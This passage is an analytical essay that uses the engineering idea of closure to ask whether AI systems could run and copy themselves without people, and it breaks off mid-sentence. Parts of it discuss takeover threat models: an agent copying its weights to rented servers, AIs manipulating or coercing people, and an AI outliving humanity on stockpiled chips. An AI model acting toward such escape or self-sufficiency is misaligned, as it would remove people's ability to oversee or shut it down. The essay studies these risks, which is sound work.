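# Matter, energy and control closure as a test of whether an AI system could sustain itself without people

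## What closure means and where the three dimensions come from

Closure is an engineering test for machines that build copies of themselves. A factory is closed if it can make all of its own parts, down to the last screw, cable and circuit, and can also power and direct the work of building and running another factory. A factory that cannot make every part is not closed, and it needs outside help to build a second one.

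The idea of closure comes from plans for a factory on the Moon. It bears on artificial intelligence because an AI system also depends on physical things that people make and repair, such as chips, power lines, cooling equipment and buildings. The question of whether an AI system could carry on without people tends to get vague answers, and closure breaks it into parts that can be checked.

### A factory on the Moon

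The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines, starting in the late 1940s. In his best-known version, a machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. Following instructions on a memory tape, it picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, and either throws it back or adds it to the duplicate it is building. When the duplicate is complete, the machine gives it a copy of the tape and switches it on.

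Von Neumann's machine can reproduce only because someone has stocked its surroundings with parts. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) points out in its chapter on replication that the machine doesn't have to make these parts, which are already fairly sophisticated. The chapter also imagines an easier case, in which a robot reproduces just by inserting a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. This involves no paradox, but it isn't much of an achievement, and it leaves open the more interesting question of where the nearly finished robot came from.

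NASA had a practical reason to study self-replication. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that a working group in 1979 considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of landed equipment. An ordinary production line would need 6,000 years, while a line that first made more production lines would need fewer than 20. The next summer, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education ran a ten-week study at the University of Santa Clara. Its leaders had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems as too controversial, but Robert Frosch, NASA's administrator, joined the group in the third week and insisted on including them. Four participants (Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen) then broke away to form a replication team.

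One of the team's designs was a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, unpack itself, and then produce 100 tons of its own components each working year. The team called its figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. NASA's next leadership declined to fund it.

Freitas took part in the study and edited its report, and two decades later he wrote the 2004 book with the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. Sipper (2005), in *Book Review*, called the book the definitive reference on its subject. But the book is partly Freitas restating his own framework, so its agreement with the report should not count as independent confirmation of either.

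### Matter, energy and control

The NASA team's general question was whether what a system can do equals or exceeds what it is made of and what it needs. They then named three requirements.

- Matter closure: can the system handle and shape matter in every way that its own complete construction requires?
- Energy closure: can the system generate enough energy, "in the proper format", to power its own construction?
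- Information closure: can the system "successfully command and control" every process that goes into building itself?

Freitas and Merkle repeated the three requirements almost word for word in 2004, changing "format" to "forms". They added evidence that each can be met: American manufacturing for matter and energy, and computer viruses for information. They also changed the conclusion, from the 1980 version's statement that a system that passes may be capable of replication to the stronger claim that it may be capable of *autonomous* replication. That claim is hard to square with what they go on to write about economies run by people.

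"Control closure" is a better name for the third requirement than "information closure," because the definition concerns who directs the work. "Information closure" misleadingly suggests that the system only has to own its blueprints. Elsewhere in the book, Freitas and Merkle distinguish closure of the description from closure of process control. A factory could hold a perfect set of its own plans and still have no means of scheduling a repair. A machine can also copy its own structure without storing any plans, provided that somebody transmits the instructions one by one, which Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture.

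The requirements also depend on each other. In the NASA seed design, mining robots and a chemical plant supply the matter, a 22-ton roof of solar cells supplies the electricity, and a central computer of about two tons controls the factory. But the factory also has to make the solar cells and the computer. If it cannot make solar cells, it already fails on matter, and it will fail on energy as soon as it tries to power a second factory.

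### Vitamins

Hardly anything has complete closure. A system has partial closure when it could copy itself except for some vital input of matter, energy or control that must come from outside. Humans are the standard example because, unlike most vertebrates, they cannot make their own vitamin C. Freitas and Merkle accept that humans therefore lack complete matter closure and would not count as "self"-replicating in the strictest sense.

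People have done well despite failing the test. A system that fails depends on its surroundings for something, and how much this matters depends on how reliably the surroundings provide it. People need vitamin C from their food, for example, which is a trivial dependency near an orange tree but a fatal one on a long voyage without fruit.

Engineers use the term "vitamin part" for a part that a nearly closed system must still import, usually because it is light and hard to make. According to Freitas and Merkle, early studies of space manufacturing concluded that factories could reach 90–96% closure, though these factories were not trying to copy themselves. They would still have to import items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, calculated that at 96% closure a lunar project would have to launch only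 one twenty-fifth of the material. He also explained that microchips usually top lists of vitamin parts because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips, a ratio that Freitas and Merkle put at roughly 35,000 to 1. They expected machines that assemble parts molecule by molecule to avoid this problem, but nobody makes AI hardware that way.

The NASA team measured partial closure with the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of outside supplies over some period divided by the mass of all the inputs that replication needs in that period. A factory that needs 100 tons a year and imports 4 scores 4%, and a fully closed one scores zero. The ratio is useful for estimating launch costs, but it is a poor measure of independence because the factory would stop replicating entirely without those 4 tons. It also leaves out instructions, which have no mass. A factory that operators on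 Earth ran entirely by radio could therefore score zero, even though the NASA team gave that arrangement as its example of partial information closure.

A system can lack processes as well as parts. Freitas and Merkle use the term "vitamin processes" for operations that a replicator cannot carry out internally, and they treat a replicator as more parasitic the more of these it needs. Their extreme case is the tapeworm, which has no digestive system because its host digests its food. A replicator that specialises in one environment can shed subsystems it would otherwise need, but this makes it vulnerable if the environment changes.

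Needing a vitamin, something it cannot make itself, can make a replicator safer. Freitas and Merkle describe a therapeutic gut bacterium from which genetic engineers removed the gene for making thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA. The gut supplies thymidine naturally, but outside it the bacteria die within 72 hours. Freitas and Merkle recommend deliberately building such dependencies into artificial replicators, through vitamin parts or reliance on broadcast instructions, so that the machines cannot multiply outside a controlled setting. A vitamin works as a safeguard only if its supply is controlled, so it fails if the ingredient occurs in the wild or several parties will sell it.

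### All parts, enough parts, soon enough

A factory that can make one ball bearing has not shown that it can make ten thousand of them by December. The NASA team therefore split closure a second way, which applies to each of the three requirements:

| Kind of closure | What it asks about parts | What the designer does after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | Can the system make all of them? | Adds machines |
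| Quantitative | Can it make enough of them? | Adds machines |
| Throughput | Can it make them fast enough? | Allows more time, or redesigns the machines |

Only throughput closure depends on a deadline. A seed factory that can make all its own parts in any quantity needed, but only at 50 tons a year, would miss the team's target of one copy a year but meet a target of one copy every two years. The lunar planners could choose their deadline, but when a system's parts are wearing out, the deadline depends partly on how long those parts last.

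The team turned this into a procedure that applies all three tests to each of eleven functions, for 33 questions altogether. Nine of the functions concern making and handling physical objects: assembling machines, assembling their subassemblies, machining parts, extracting materials, mining minerals, transporting, verifying and storing all these things, and repairing the system's own subsystems. The other two are computer control and power for the whole system. This was a reasonable way for people designing a mine and a foundry on the Moon to divide up the work, but it made the checklist much more detailed about matter than about management.

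Each machine added after a "no" answer has parts of its own, which the system must also be able to make. By the team's rule, if making each part requires, on average, more than one new part that the design did not already include, the list of parts grows forever and closure is impossible. If the average is below one, the list converges. For example, a design that starts with 1,000 parts and requires an average of 0.5 new parts for each will add 500, then 250, then 125 and so on, settling at 2,000. At an average of 0.9, it settles at 10,000. Closure can therefore be possible in principle but still require a factory many times larger than the designer first drew. The team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

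They acknowledged that the whole procedure was workable in theory but cumbersome. They did carry out the calculations for raw materials, comparing the elements in lunar soil with those the factory would need. Most of the few later attempts that Freitas and Merkle found also covered only materials, and only the first row of the table. Quantity, speed, energy and control have had less attention.

### Closed does not mean sealed

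A closed factory is still open in the thermodynamic sense, since soil and sunlight go in and slag comes out. It counts as closed because its inputs are of local origin and it can manage them itself, without human intervention. The NASA team distinguished closure from isolation in this way after Ewald Heer of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected in 1980 that a truly isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its environment, cannot replicate without violating the laws of thermodynamics. The team agreed with him about isolated systems.

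A closed system can therefore mine local material but cannot depend on supply ships. This distinction is easy to apply on the Moon, where the only local resources are rock and sunlight and everything else arrives by rocket. It is harder to apply on Earth, where the local surroundings also include warehouses, power grids and several billion people.

### Economies with people in them

The people are a problem for the definition. Full closure seems to exist already, which is the best evidence that it is possible. The industrial world's factories make the machines that fill them. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Friedman asked where else the machines came from. He was writing about American factories, but those import a good deal, so the argument works better for the world's factories together. It is a strong argument for matter and energy.

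It also has people working in every factory. Critics objected that such an economy relies on people having children and would soon cease without them. Freitas and Merkle answered that if medicine abolished ageing, a population that never reproduced could run the factories indefinitely. They added that, in any case, an economy that produces all of its own structure is "properly termed self-replicating", whether humans control it remotely or it runs by itself. The NASA team had taken the same view in 1980, when they remarked that people might live inside the lunar factory and help it operate, since "manned machine economies can also self-replicate".

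Neither answer helps someone who wants to know what happens when the people are gone. The first assumes that the people remain and never die. The second is a decision about how to use a word. It is also hard to reconcile with the same authors' account of partial closure, in which supervision from Earth is an outside input that the factory needs to replicate. The two are consistent if people who live in the factory count as part of the system, making it closed, while people at a console on Earth count as an input it lacks. The same people doing the same job can therefore make a system pass or fail, depending on where the analyst draws its boundary. A system can meet this definition of closure and still depend on people.

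Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit shows how loosely the term "closure" can be used. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making cars. Ford supplied the plant with ore, lumber, limestone, coal and rubber from his own mines, mills, quarries, coal fields and Brazilian plantations, and the plant turned them into steel, glass, tires and engines. The Henry Ford, the museum that runs tours of the site, says in *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025) that the Rouge came to produce virtually every component of the Model T and generated all its own electricity, but that Ford never achieved the self-sufficiency he wanted and always had at least 6,000 suppliers. Employment at the plant reached 103,000 in 1929.

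The example has a more basic problem. The Rouge made cars, tractors and boats, but it did not make another plant like itself. To pass the test, it would have had to produce its own coke ovens, blast furnaces and rolling mills, and making every part of a car doesn't show that a factory can make those.

Freitas and Merkle include a question from Evan Malone that comes close to the modern worry. He asked whether a factory in which humans carry out an AI's commands would be more or less self-replicating than one in which humans command robots. They list the question among the design choices for replicators but don't answer it. By the definition of control closure, the AI in the first factory could meet the test for control and still need people for every physical step.

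### From factories to AI systems

The 2004 book briefly discusses artificial intelligence, separately from closure and mostly in terms of how much computing and memory it would need. Freitas and Merkle estimated that human-equivalent computing would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, while even a sophisticated cell-repair robot would need at most 10⁹. Descriptions of known replicators took at most 10¹² bits, and usually far fewer, while common estimates for a human memory started at 10¹³. Replication therefore looked easier by several orders of magnitude. They concluded that useful replicators would probably arrive long before AI, that the first ones would have no AI, and that adding it would make a replicator harder to build and more dangerous.

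Capable AI came first and is in daily use, while nobody has built the lunar factory. The book treats AI as something that a replicator might one day carry, and its account of closure deals with factories and molecular machines. Applying the test to AI systems therefore extends it, and it fits them imperfectly. In the lunar design, the computer is a two-ton component of a 100-ton factory. For an AI system, the question is whether the software could survive, and the factory is something it would need to acquire.

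A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. They are stored as a file, so anyone with access and enough storage can copy them. Accelerator chips are specialised processors that do the arithmetic when a model runs. A data center is a building that houses many of these chips and their power supply, cooling and network connections. An agent is a model connected by software to tools, so it can pursue a goal over many steps by running programs, sending messages or placing orders. Rented compute is time on somebody else's chips, usually bought by the hour over the internet.

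Von Neumann's machine had a tape and a body. An AI system's weights correspond to the tape and are easy to copy, while its chips and data centers correspond to the body. An agent that copies its weights onto a rented server has reproduced in about the same sense as the robot with the fuse, because someone else had already built the rest.

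## Choosing the system, the time span and the loss it must survive

Whether an AI system is closed depends on what counts as part of it, what it has to keep doing and for how long, and what it has to do without. The lunar planners barely had to think about these questions because their factory would be alone on the Moon. AI systems share a planet with the people who supply them, so an analyst has to decide each one.

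The servers on a hypothetical campus of data centers draw 100 megawatts (MW), and cooling needs more power. If each server has eight accelerators and draws 12 kilowatts, the campus has about 8,300 servers and 67,000 accelerators. It has a grid connection, some spare parts and AI agents running on its chips, but no power station, mine or chip factory.

### Where the system ends

An analyst could draw the boundary around a single agent, which has the advantage of being the unit people deploy, investigate and switch off. But an agent on the campus owns no chips and generates no electricity, so it fails on matter and energy however capable it is.

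The campus as a whole is a better choice for an engineer, who can list its parts, measure how often they break and check which ones the system could repair. It will still fail the test, because data centers don't make chips, but the engineer will have a list of what is missing.

Only the widest boundary has much chance of passing. It includes all AI systems and the mines, factories, power plants and robots that support them. But it is hard to decide where this boundary should end, as Clara Collier pointed out in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Chips and energy are easy to name, but they also depend on mining and logistics, and Collier found it very hard to separate all this from the rest of the economy. The widest boundary also includes rival companies' AI systems. Even if all of them together could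 keep going, one company's model might not be able to without the others' help.

### Running, maintaining and growing

The least demanding standard is that the system keeps running on what it already has. This requires no mine or factory, and it is all a system needs at first if it loses its suppliers. But no system can run this way forever, so the standard means little without a time span. Unlike a system that can run for only a week, one that can run for thirty years may have time to build what it lacks.

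A system that maintains itself replaces its parts as they fail and can keep running indefinitely. A system that grows also makes more of itself. The NASA team wanted its seed factory to grow, and growth is also what matters to anyone worried about AI systems expanding.

The main jump in difficulty is from running a system to maintaining it, because replacing even one accelerator without outside help takes an industry that covers every stage from quarrying to the finished chip. A system that has such an industry can grow largely by running it harder and finding more ore and power.

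### What the system has to do without

The simplest loss to analyse is the death of everyone, because it requires no assumptions about politics or markets. It also bears directly on whether an AI could cause human extinction and outlive it. But this scenario makes survival easier for the AI, because warehouses, fuel and all the chips people owned would remain, and the AI would not have to compete with people for electricity.

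Alternatively, people could stay alive but refuse to deal with this particular system. A shutdown would look like this, so this case is the most useful one for a company or government that wants to know whether it could still shut the system down. The campus might do worse than after an extinction, because the grid operator can cut off its power the same afternoon and the owners can collect the chips. But the world's factories are still running, and the system may be able to steal from them or find someone willing to deal with it anyway.

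If ordinary trade continues, the system can fill any gap with purchased inputs, meaning anything it gets by paying someone else. This assumption matches the world as it is, but it lets almost any system with enough money pass, so the result depends more on the system's funds than on its closure.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra draws the widest boundary, requires growth and supposes that everyone has died. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with their chips, robots and industrial base, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". She wanted a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define differently. She also pointed out that AIs that killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency would cause their own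 collapse too.

She describes what the AIs would have to do to meet each of the three standards. To avoid powering down, they would have to repair and eventually replace the equipment they run on. To make more copies, they could start by compressing themselves into smaller models or running more efficiently on the same chips, but once those gains ran out they would need more hardware. To keep growing through many orders of magnitude, they would have to find new materials and energy sources, and cope with hazards such as geomagnetic storms and their own pollution.

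The definition covers deployment as well as capability. An AI might be able to run every power plant in the world, but if people had kept those jobs and then died, it might not be able to build and position enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the work soon after AI can do it, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her. Including deployment also fits the idea of closure, which has always concerned the machines a factory contains, not those it could use if somebody delivered them.

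A system that fails this test could still be harmful. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs for them, and that they could get part of the way to self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a threshold for when machines can first manage alone. Removing all the people from any major sector today would cut its output by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, sit idle without farmers. A sector reaches "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100%, so that the machines can produce something without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would cut output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and, separately, to AI production, which covers chips,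 chip factories, their equipment makers, power plants and everything else in the supply chain.

Adequacy in production is close to what the lunar engineers called qualitative closure, in which the machines can make everything, at some pace. It doesn't guarantee survival, because the pace may be too slow. An industry that made 100 accelerators a year without people would be adequate, but it could not sustain the 100 MW campus, which would lose 3,300 a year at a 5% failure rate. Cotra also warns that the moment when research becomes adequate will be hard to spot, since nobody would hand it over to AIs that could only just cope. The same is probably true of production.

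### Another list of what needs upkeep

Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo approached the problem from the other end, by listing what an AI would have to be able to do. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, names 21 "self-sustaining technologies" in five groups:

- maintaining and replicating hardware (seven items, including self-repair, spare parts and protection from weather and animals)
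- managing energy and materials (three)
- recognition and sensing (two)
- learning and adaptation (four)
- communication and collaboration (five, of which three concern ethics)

The list covers noticing faults, adapting to surprises and keeping out intruders much better than the NASA team's eleven functions do, though a system on the Moon would not face intruders. It covers industry less well. Semiconductor factories appear only within an item on managing the life cycle of hardware, which gives them about the same weight as transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task in another). Some items, such as reinforcement learning, are methods that a system might use but could perhaps do without.

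Yamakawa also distinguishes four levels of human help: people on the spot, people who send supplies and instructions from a distance, no people on Earth, and no people in space. The remote level is a useful addition because a system might lose its repair crews but still keep its suppliers.

Yamakawa's difficulty ratings deserve less weight. He drew up the list with help from ChatGPT and then had language models score each item. From those scores, he concluded that full independence would probably take more than a century at the current level of technology. The scores rose as human help decreased in four of the five runs, but the order reversed in one of the two runs on Google's Gemini. Yamakawa cautions against trusting such predictions too much.

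### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone while society was still something like today's would probably doom itself. People run the power plants, and countless parts of the grid break and need replacing. AI Impacts estimates that graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common accelerators, last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires a supply chain with a few key firms at each step, scattered around the world, and much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads.

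The AI might work all of this out alone, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would have a good chance of noticing, because running a chip factory is much easier to spot than lying about goals. It could instead persuade or force experts to help, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries. AI Impacts accepts that the argument only covers AIs with long-term goals, and that some killers are willing to die along with their victims.

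Critics think this overstates the AI's difficulties. One of them imagines an AI about as clever as John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, another copy of the AI can run, and when one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Solar panels last for 30 years, and the dead would have left a huge number of chips in houses and data centers. On this view, the AI could do without a chip factory on the day everyone dies, as long as it is right that it can build one later.

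An opponent answered that the power stations would fail within weeks, then conceded after realising that the imagined solar panels weren't connected to the grid. The two had been judging different systems: a campus that depends on the grid is in serious trouble within weeks, while an AI with its own panels and robots might have decades. The scavenging story assumes robots good enough for the work and an AI able to direct them, which is a large part of what it needs to show. However long the chips last, AI Impacts is still right that a plan to build the factory later depends on untested skills.

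### How long a stock of chips lasts

The disagreement about chip life is easier to settle, at least roughly. Suppose that each accelerator has the same chance of failing in any year, whatever its age, and that nobody repairs or replaces any. If the failure rate is *r* per year, a stock of *N* chips shrinks to *N*e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. It therefore falls to the number needed, *n*, after

*t* = ln(*N*/*n*) / *r* years.

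If the AI on the campus could run on 6,700 of its 67,000 accelerators, it would have a tenfold surplus, which would last ln(10)/*r* years. With a mean life of six years, the middle of the AI Impacts range, *r* is 1/6 and the surplus lasts about 14 years. If 5% of the accelerators fail each year, it lasts 46 years.

Survival time grows much more slowly than the surplus. If the AI could survive on a single eight-chip server, the surplus would be more than 8,000-fold, but the time would only quadruple, to about 54 years at the six-year mean life.

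Managing the chips better could help more. In the formula, every chip ages at once, but an AI with ten times the chips it needs could switch most of them off. If idle chips did not age, only the running ones would fail, and the spares would last (*N*/*n* − 1)/*r* years. That is 54 years if chips last six years on average, and 180 years if 5% fail each year. The AI could also reduce *n* by making its software more efficient. If *n* fell each year by at least the percentage of chips that failed, the stock would not run short while the improvements continued.

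It is unclear which failure rate to use. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the common belief that AI chips last three years at most to an anonymous Google architect, apparently speaking in a paid interview for investors. Firms depreciate their accelerators over five or six years, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes, but that is an accounting choice and investors dispute it. Owners often retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where power is scarce, a newer chip that does more work per watt can make an old one not worth running. An AI with surplus chips and no customers might keep running the old ones anyway. Fortune (2025) cites analysts who wrote that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old accelerators at full utilization.

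The best recent measurement comes from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a training job with about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about 32% of these. With eight GPUs per server, that is a fault rate of roughly 3.3% per GPU per year. For Meta's earlier Llama 3 training run, Tom's Hardware reported 148 GPU faults and 72 memory faults among 16,384 GPUs in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

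Both figures are probably too high as death rates, since an interruption doesn't mean a chip has died. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 504 new GPUs that produced ten errors in 55 days, which would be 13% a year if each error had meant a dead GPU. The standard remedy for all ten was a restart or a reset. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted replacements in *DumpsterCluster*. They ran 128 second-hand GPUs, of a model released in 2018, for a year and had to replace one. However, they had removed weak cards beforehand, and one failure is very little evidence. Even if the true rate were 3% a year, there would be a one in ten chance of seeing no more than one failure in a year.

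Researchers use Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs, for longer records. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, takes a rate of 0.3 a year from Titan because its GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. That average seems to include only the GPUs that failed. *SSH-Net* (2026) lists 4,220 first failures among 19,319 Titan GPUs. Over some 110,000 GPU-years of operation, that is about 4% a year.

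| Basis for the failure rate | Failures per year | Years a twofold surplus lasts | Years a tenfold surplus lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, from Titan | 30% | 2 | 8 |
| Six-year mean life | 17% | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 3 training, from Tom's Hardware | 9% | 8 | 26 |
| Round figure | 5% | 14 | 46 |
| Titan first failures, from *SSH-Net* | 4% | 17 | 58 |
| Meta's later job, from Salpekar and colleagues | 3.3% | 21 | 70 |

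The lower failure rates seem more credible, so the critics have the stronger argument about chips. An AI with a comfortable surplus would probably have decades before it ran out. The figures in the last column go beyond the evidence, however, because nobody has run accelerators for 50 years and the figures assume that chips don't fail more often as they age.

### What the formula leaves out

An AI system lasts only until it runs out of any one essential part, even if its accelerators still work. In the year that Cao and colleagues replaced only one GPU, they also replaced two network cards and five CPUs. Their 16 servers held at most 32 CPUs, so about one in six failed that year. At that rate, a stock of ten times as many CPUs as the system needs would fall to the minimum in 15 years. This estimate is based on a small number of failures, and the parts were old. Some AI clusters have much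 higher overall failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of 2–5% of hardware failing each month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor.

The formula also treats every failure as independent. On Titan, where cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, GPUs near the top failed sooner. Even within the bottom cage, the coolest part of the cabinet, Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that over 90% of GPUs in the best positions still worked after six years, compared with a little over 60% in the worst. An analyst can allow for such differences by adjusting the average failure rate. A fire or flood that destroys a whole hall is harder to account for, because the size of the surplus then matters less than whether it was all in one building.

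Software can handle many resets, but some failures need a person to clear them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU error on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois that took a server out of action for 23 hours, until it had drained its jobs and rebooted. If nothing on site can do the engineers' work, an accelerator that only needs a reset may never return to service.

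Delta also had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply, and none from GPU errors. People restored the system each time. On a campus without people, the first such outage could leave tens of thousands of working accelerators unusable.

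## Can the system make all its own parts?

Replacing a failed accelerator requires a chip plant. The plant needs machines made in other factories, and those factories need machines too. Matter closure depends on whether this chain leads back to things the system can already make.

### Listing the parts

An analyst can follow the chain by writing a list:

1. Write down every part of the system.
2. Write down the machines that make each part, leaving out any already on the list.
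3. Break the new machines down into parts, again leaving out repeats.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

If the list ends, it describes a complete industry, because each item on it can be made using items on the list. Loops don't stop the list from ending. Chip-making machines contain chips, for example, but chips are already on the list. The system needs some chips to start with, and the campus has plenty.

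In *Feasibility*, a section of its report, the NASA team proposed taking real machines through much the same stages. A robot arm would start by building a copy of itself from finished parts. The copy would then have to build another copy, which the team called the Fertility Test. In a later phase, people would supply only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so the robot would also have to make the parts, the machines that make parts, and the parts of those machines. In the last phase, the robot would get only ore and soil. Robots that assemble servers from a warehouse of components would still be in the first phase.

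By the NASA team's rule, the list ends only if each part calls for fewer than one new part on average. If that average is *m*, each round adds *m* times as many parts as the round before, so a design that starts with *n* parts grows to

*n* + *nm* + *nm*² + … = *n*/(1 − *m*)

parts. A design with 1,000 parts becomes 5,000 parts at *m* = 0.8 and 20,000 at *m* = 0.95.

When *m* is close to 1, small errors in estimating it greatly change the predicted number of parts. An analyst who estimates 0.98 when the true value is 0.99 will plan for 50,000 parts and need 100,000. Counting the parts also takes more rounds as *m* rises. The analyst must work through about 31 rounds at *m* = 0.8, and about 135 at *m* = 0.95, before a round adds less than one part.

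The list should end eventually. *Self-replicating systems* (Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980) starts from the fact that taking apart every existing machine would yield a finite number of parts, many of them common types such as shafts, motors and wiring. Making them takes fewer kinds of operation than there are parts, and fewer machines than operations, because one machine can often make several things. So as the list grows, new machines consist more and more of parts already on it, and *m* falls. But this only shows that the list can't grow beyond every kind of machine in the world, and an AI system would ideally need a much shorter one.

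### What the average hides

Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 parts are ordinary and require an average of 0.1 new parts each. The other ten, such as chips and precision lenses, require 50 each. The overall average is about 0.6, so the formula gives a final list of about 2,500 parts. But if two of the 50 new parts for each difficult part are just as difficult, the number of difficult parts doubles every round, from ten to 20 to 40. By the second round the average is 1.8, and the list keeps growing until the difficult parts start to repeat. The formula misses this growth because it assumes the average stays at 0.6.

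Parts that nobody in the system knows how to make cause a worse problem. If an analyst can't name the machines needed to make a part, that part counts as requiring zero new parts, which lowers the average. A low *m* can therefore reflect either good engineering or the analyst's ignorance of how parts are made.

### Extracting the elements

The NASA team did its sums for chemical elements, which are easier to list than parts because there are only about a hundred. For an element *n* (here a label, not a number of parts), the calculation uses three quantities:

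- *O*ₙ, the element's share of the finished product by mass
- *I*ₙ, its share of the raw soil
- *E*ₙ, the fraction of it that processing recovers from the soil

A kilogram of product contains *O*ₙ kilograms of the element. A kilogram of soil yields *E*ₙ × *I*ₙ kilograms. Dividing one by the other gives the extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of product:

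*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ)

Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the lunar soil in the team's data, and the team assumed 93% recovery. A product that is one-tenth aluminium therefore needs about 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram of product.

The ratio for the whole factory, *R*, depends on how the factory processes the soil. If it needs a fresh load for each element, *R* is the sum of the individual ratios. If it can extract every element in turn from the same load, *R* is the largest of those ratios, so the element that is hardest to obtain determines how much the factory digs. The team assumed that the lunar factory would mostly work the second way.

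A factory can also dig less than it needs and accept a shortfall. If *R* is at least *R*ₙ, the factory gets all it needs of the element, and the element contributes its full share, *C*ₙ = *O*ₙ. Otherwise the element contributes *C*ₙ = *O*ₙ × *R*/*R*ₙ. Total closure, *C*, is the sum of all the elements' contributions and reaches 1 when nothing is missing.

The team tried three guesses at what a self-copying factory would consist of. The last column below applies each result to a 100-ton seed.

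| Assumed composition | Elements | Soil per kg of factory at full closure | Soil for one 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial consumption, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tons |
| "Demandite", an average of US non-fuel consumption in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tons |
| Direct estimate for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tons |

In all three cases, the factory passed 90% closure at an *R* of only 2 to 14. The team estimated that the last few percent required one to three orders of magnitude more digging, while Freitas and Zachary (1981), using the same results, wrote one to four. Three looks right as the upper end, since even a rise in *R* from 2 to 2,984 is a factor of about 1,500.

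The team concluded that a lunar factory might do better to import the last 5–10% of what it needs, and that a fully independent one should use common elements that are easy to extract. Reducing the number of elements needed from 84 to 18 cut the amount of digging 66-fold. The advice about elements is more useful for AI hardware than the advice about imports.

The exact numbers are less reliable. The team assumed 93% recovery for every element "for simplicity", including bismuth, which makes up about three parts per billion of the soil. *R*ₙ is inversely proportional to recovery, so if a real process recovered only 9.3% of the element that is hardest to recover, the factory would have to dig ten times as much soil.

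### A factory that is 99% closed and has no copper

Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the lunar soil. Suppose that the factory is 1% copper, and that it recovers 93% of what it digs up. Then

*R* = 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0000144) ≈ 747.

To get the 10 grams of copper it needs for each kilogram of its own mass, the factory must process 747 kg of soil. If it processes only 14 kg, it gets about 0.19 grams, less than 2% of what it needs. If it gets enough of everything else, total closure is 0.99 plus 0.0002, which still rounds to 99%.

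The factory would have almost no wiring, even though the total would make it look nearly finished. Working out *R*/*R*ₙ for each element and reporting the lowest value would be more informative, because the scarcest element limits how much of a copy the factory can complete. Here the lowest value is 1.9%, so at this rate of digging, the factory would need 53 times as long as planned to build one copy.

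The Tukey ratio, the share by mass of a system's inputs that comes from outside, has the same weakness. Importing the missing 9.8 grams of copper per kilogram of factory gives a ratio of about 1%. Counting the 14 kg of soil as an input lowers the ratio to 0.07%, so a factory could improve its score by digging up more waste. The NASA team also inverted the original ratio, so readers need to know which version they are looking at.

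A gap of this kind can be fatal even if it is easy to fix. Replacing the copper with aluminium, which also conducts electricity, would reduce the soil needed to supply the same 1% to about 0.16 kg. But the designers would have to notice the gap first, so each critical part or material needs its own pass or fail, and a system passes only if all of them do.

### An accelerator is mostly copper

Real AI hardware has the same problem in a more extreme form. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) starts with an Nvidia A100, an accelerator released in 2020, which researchers had taken apart, ground up and dissolved in acid to measure its elements. They found 32 elements. Copper made up 91% of the roughly 1.5 kg, nearly all of it in the heatsink, the block of metal that draws heat away from the chip. The main chip package, including its memory, weighed about 13 grams, of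 which 3.7 grams were silicon.

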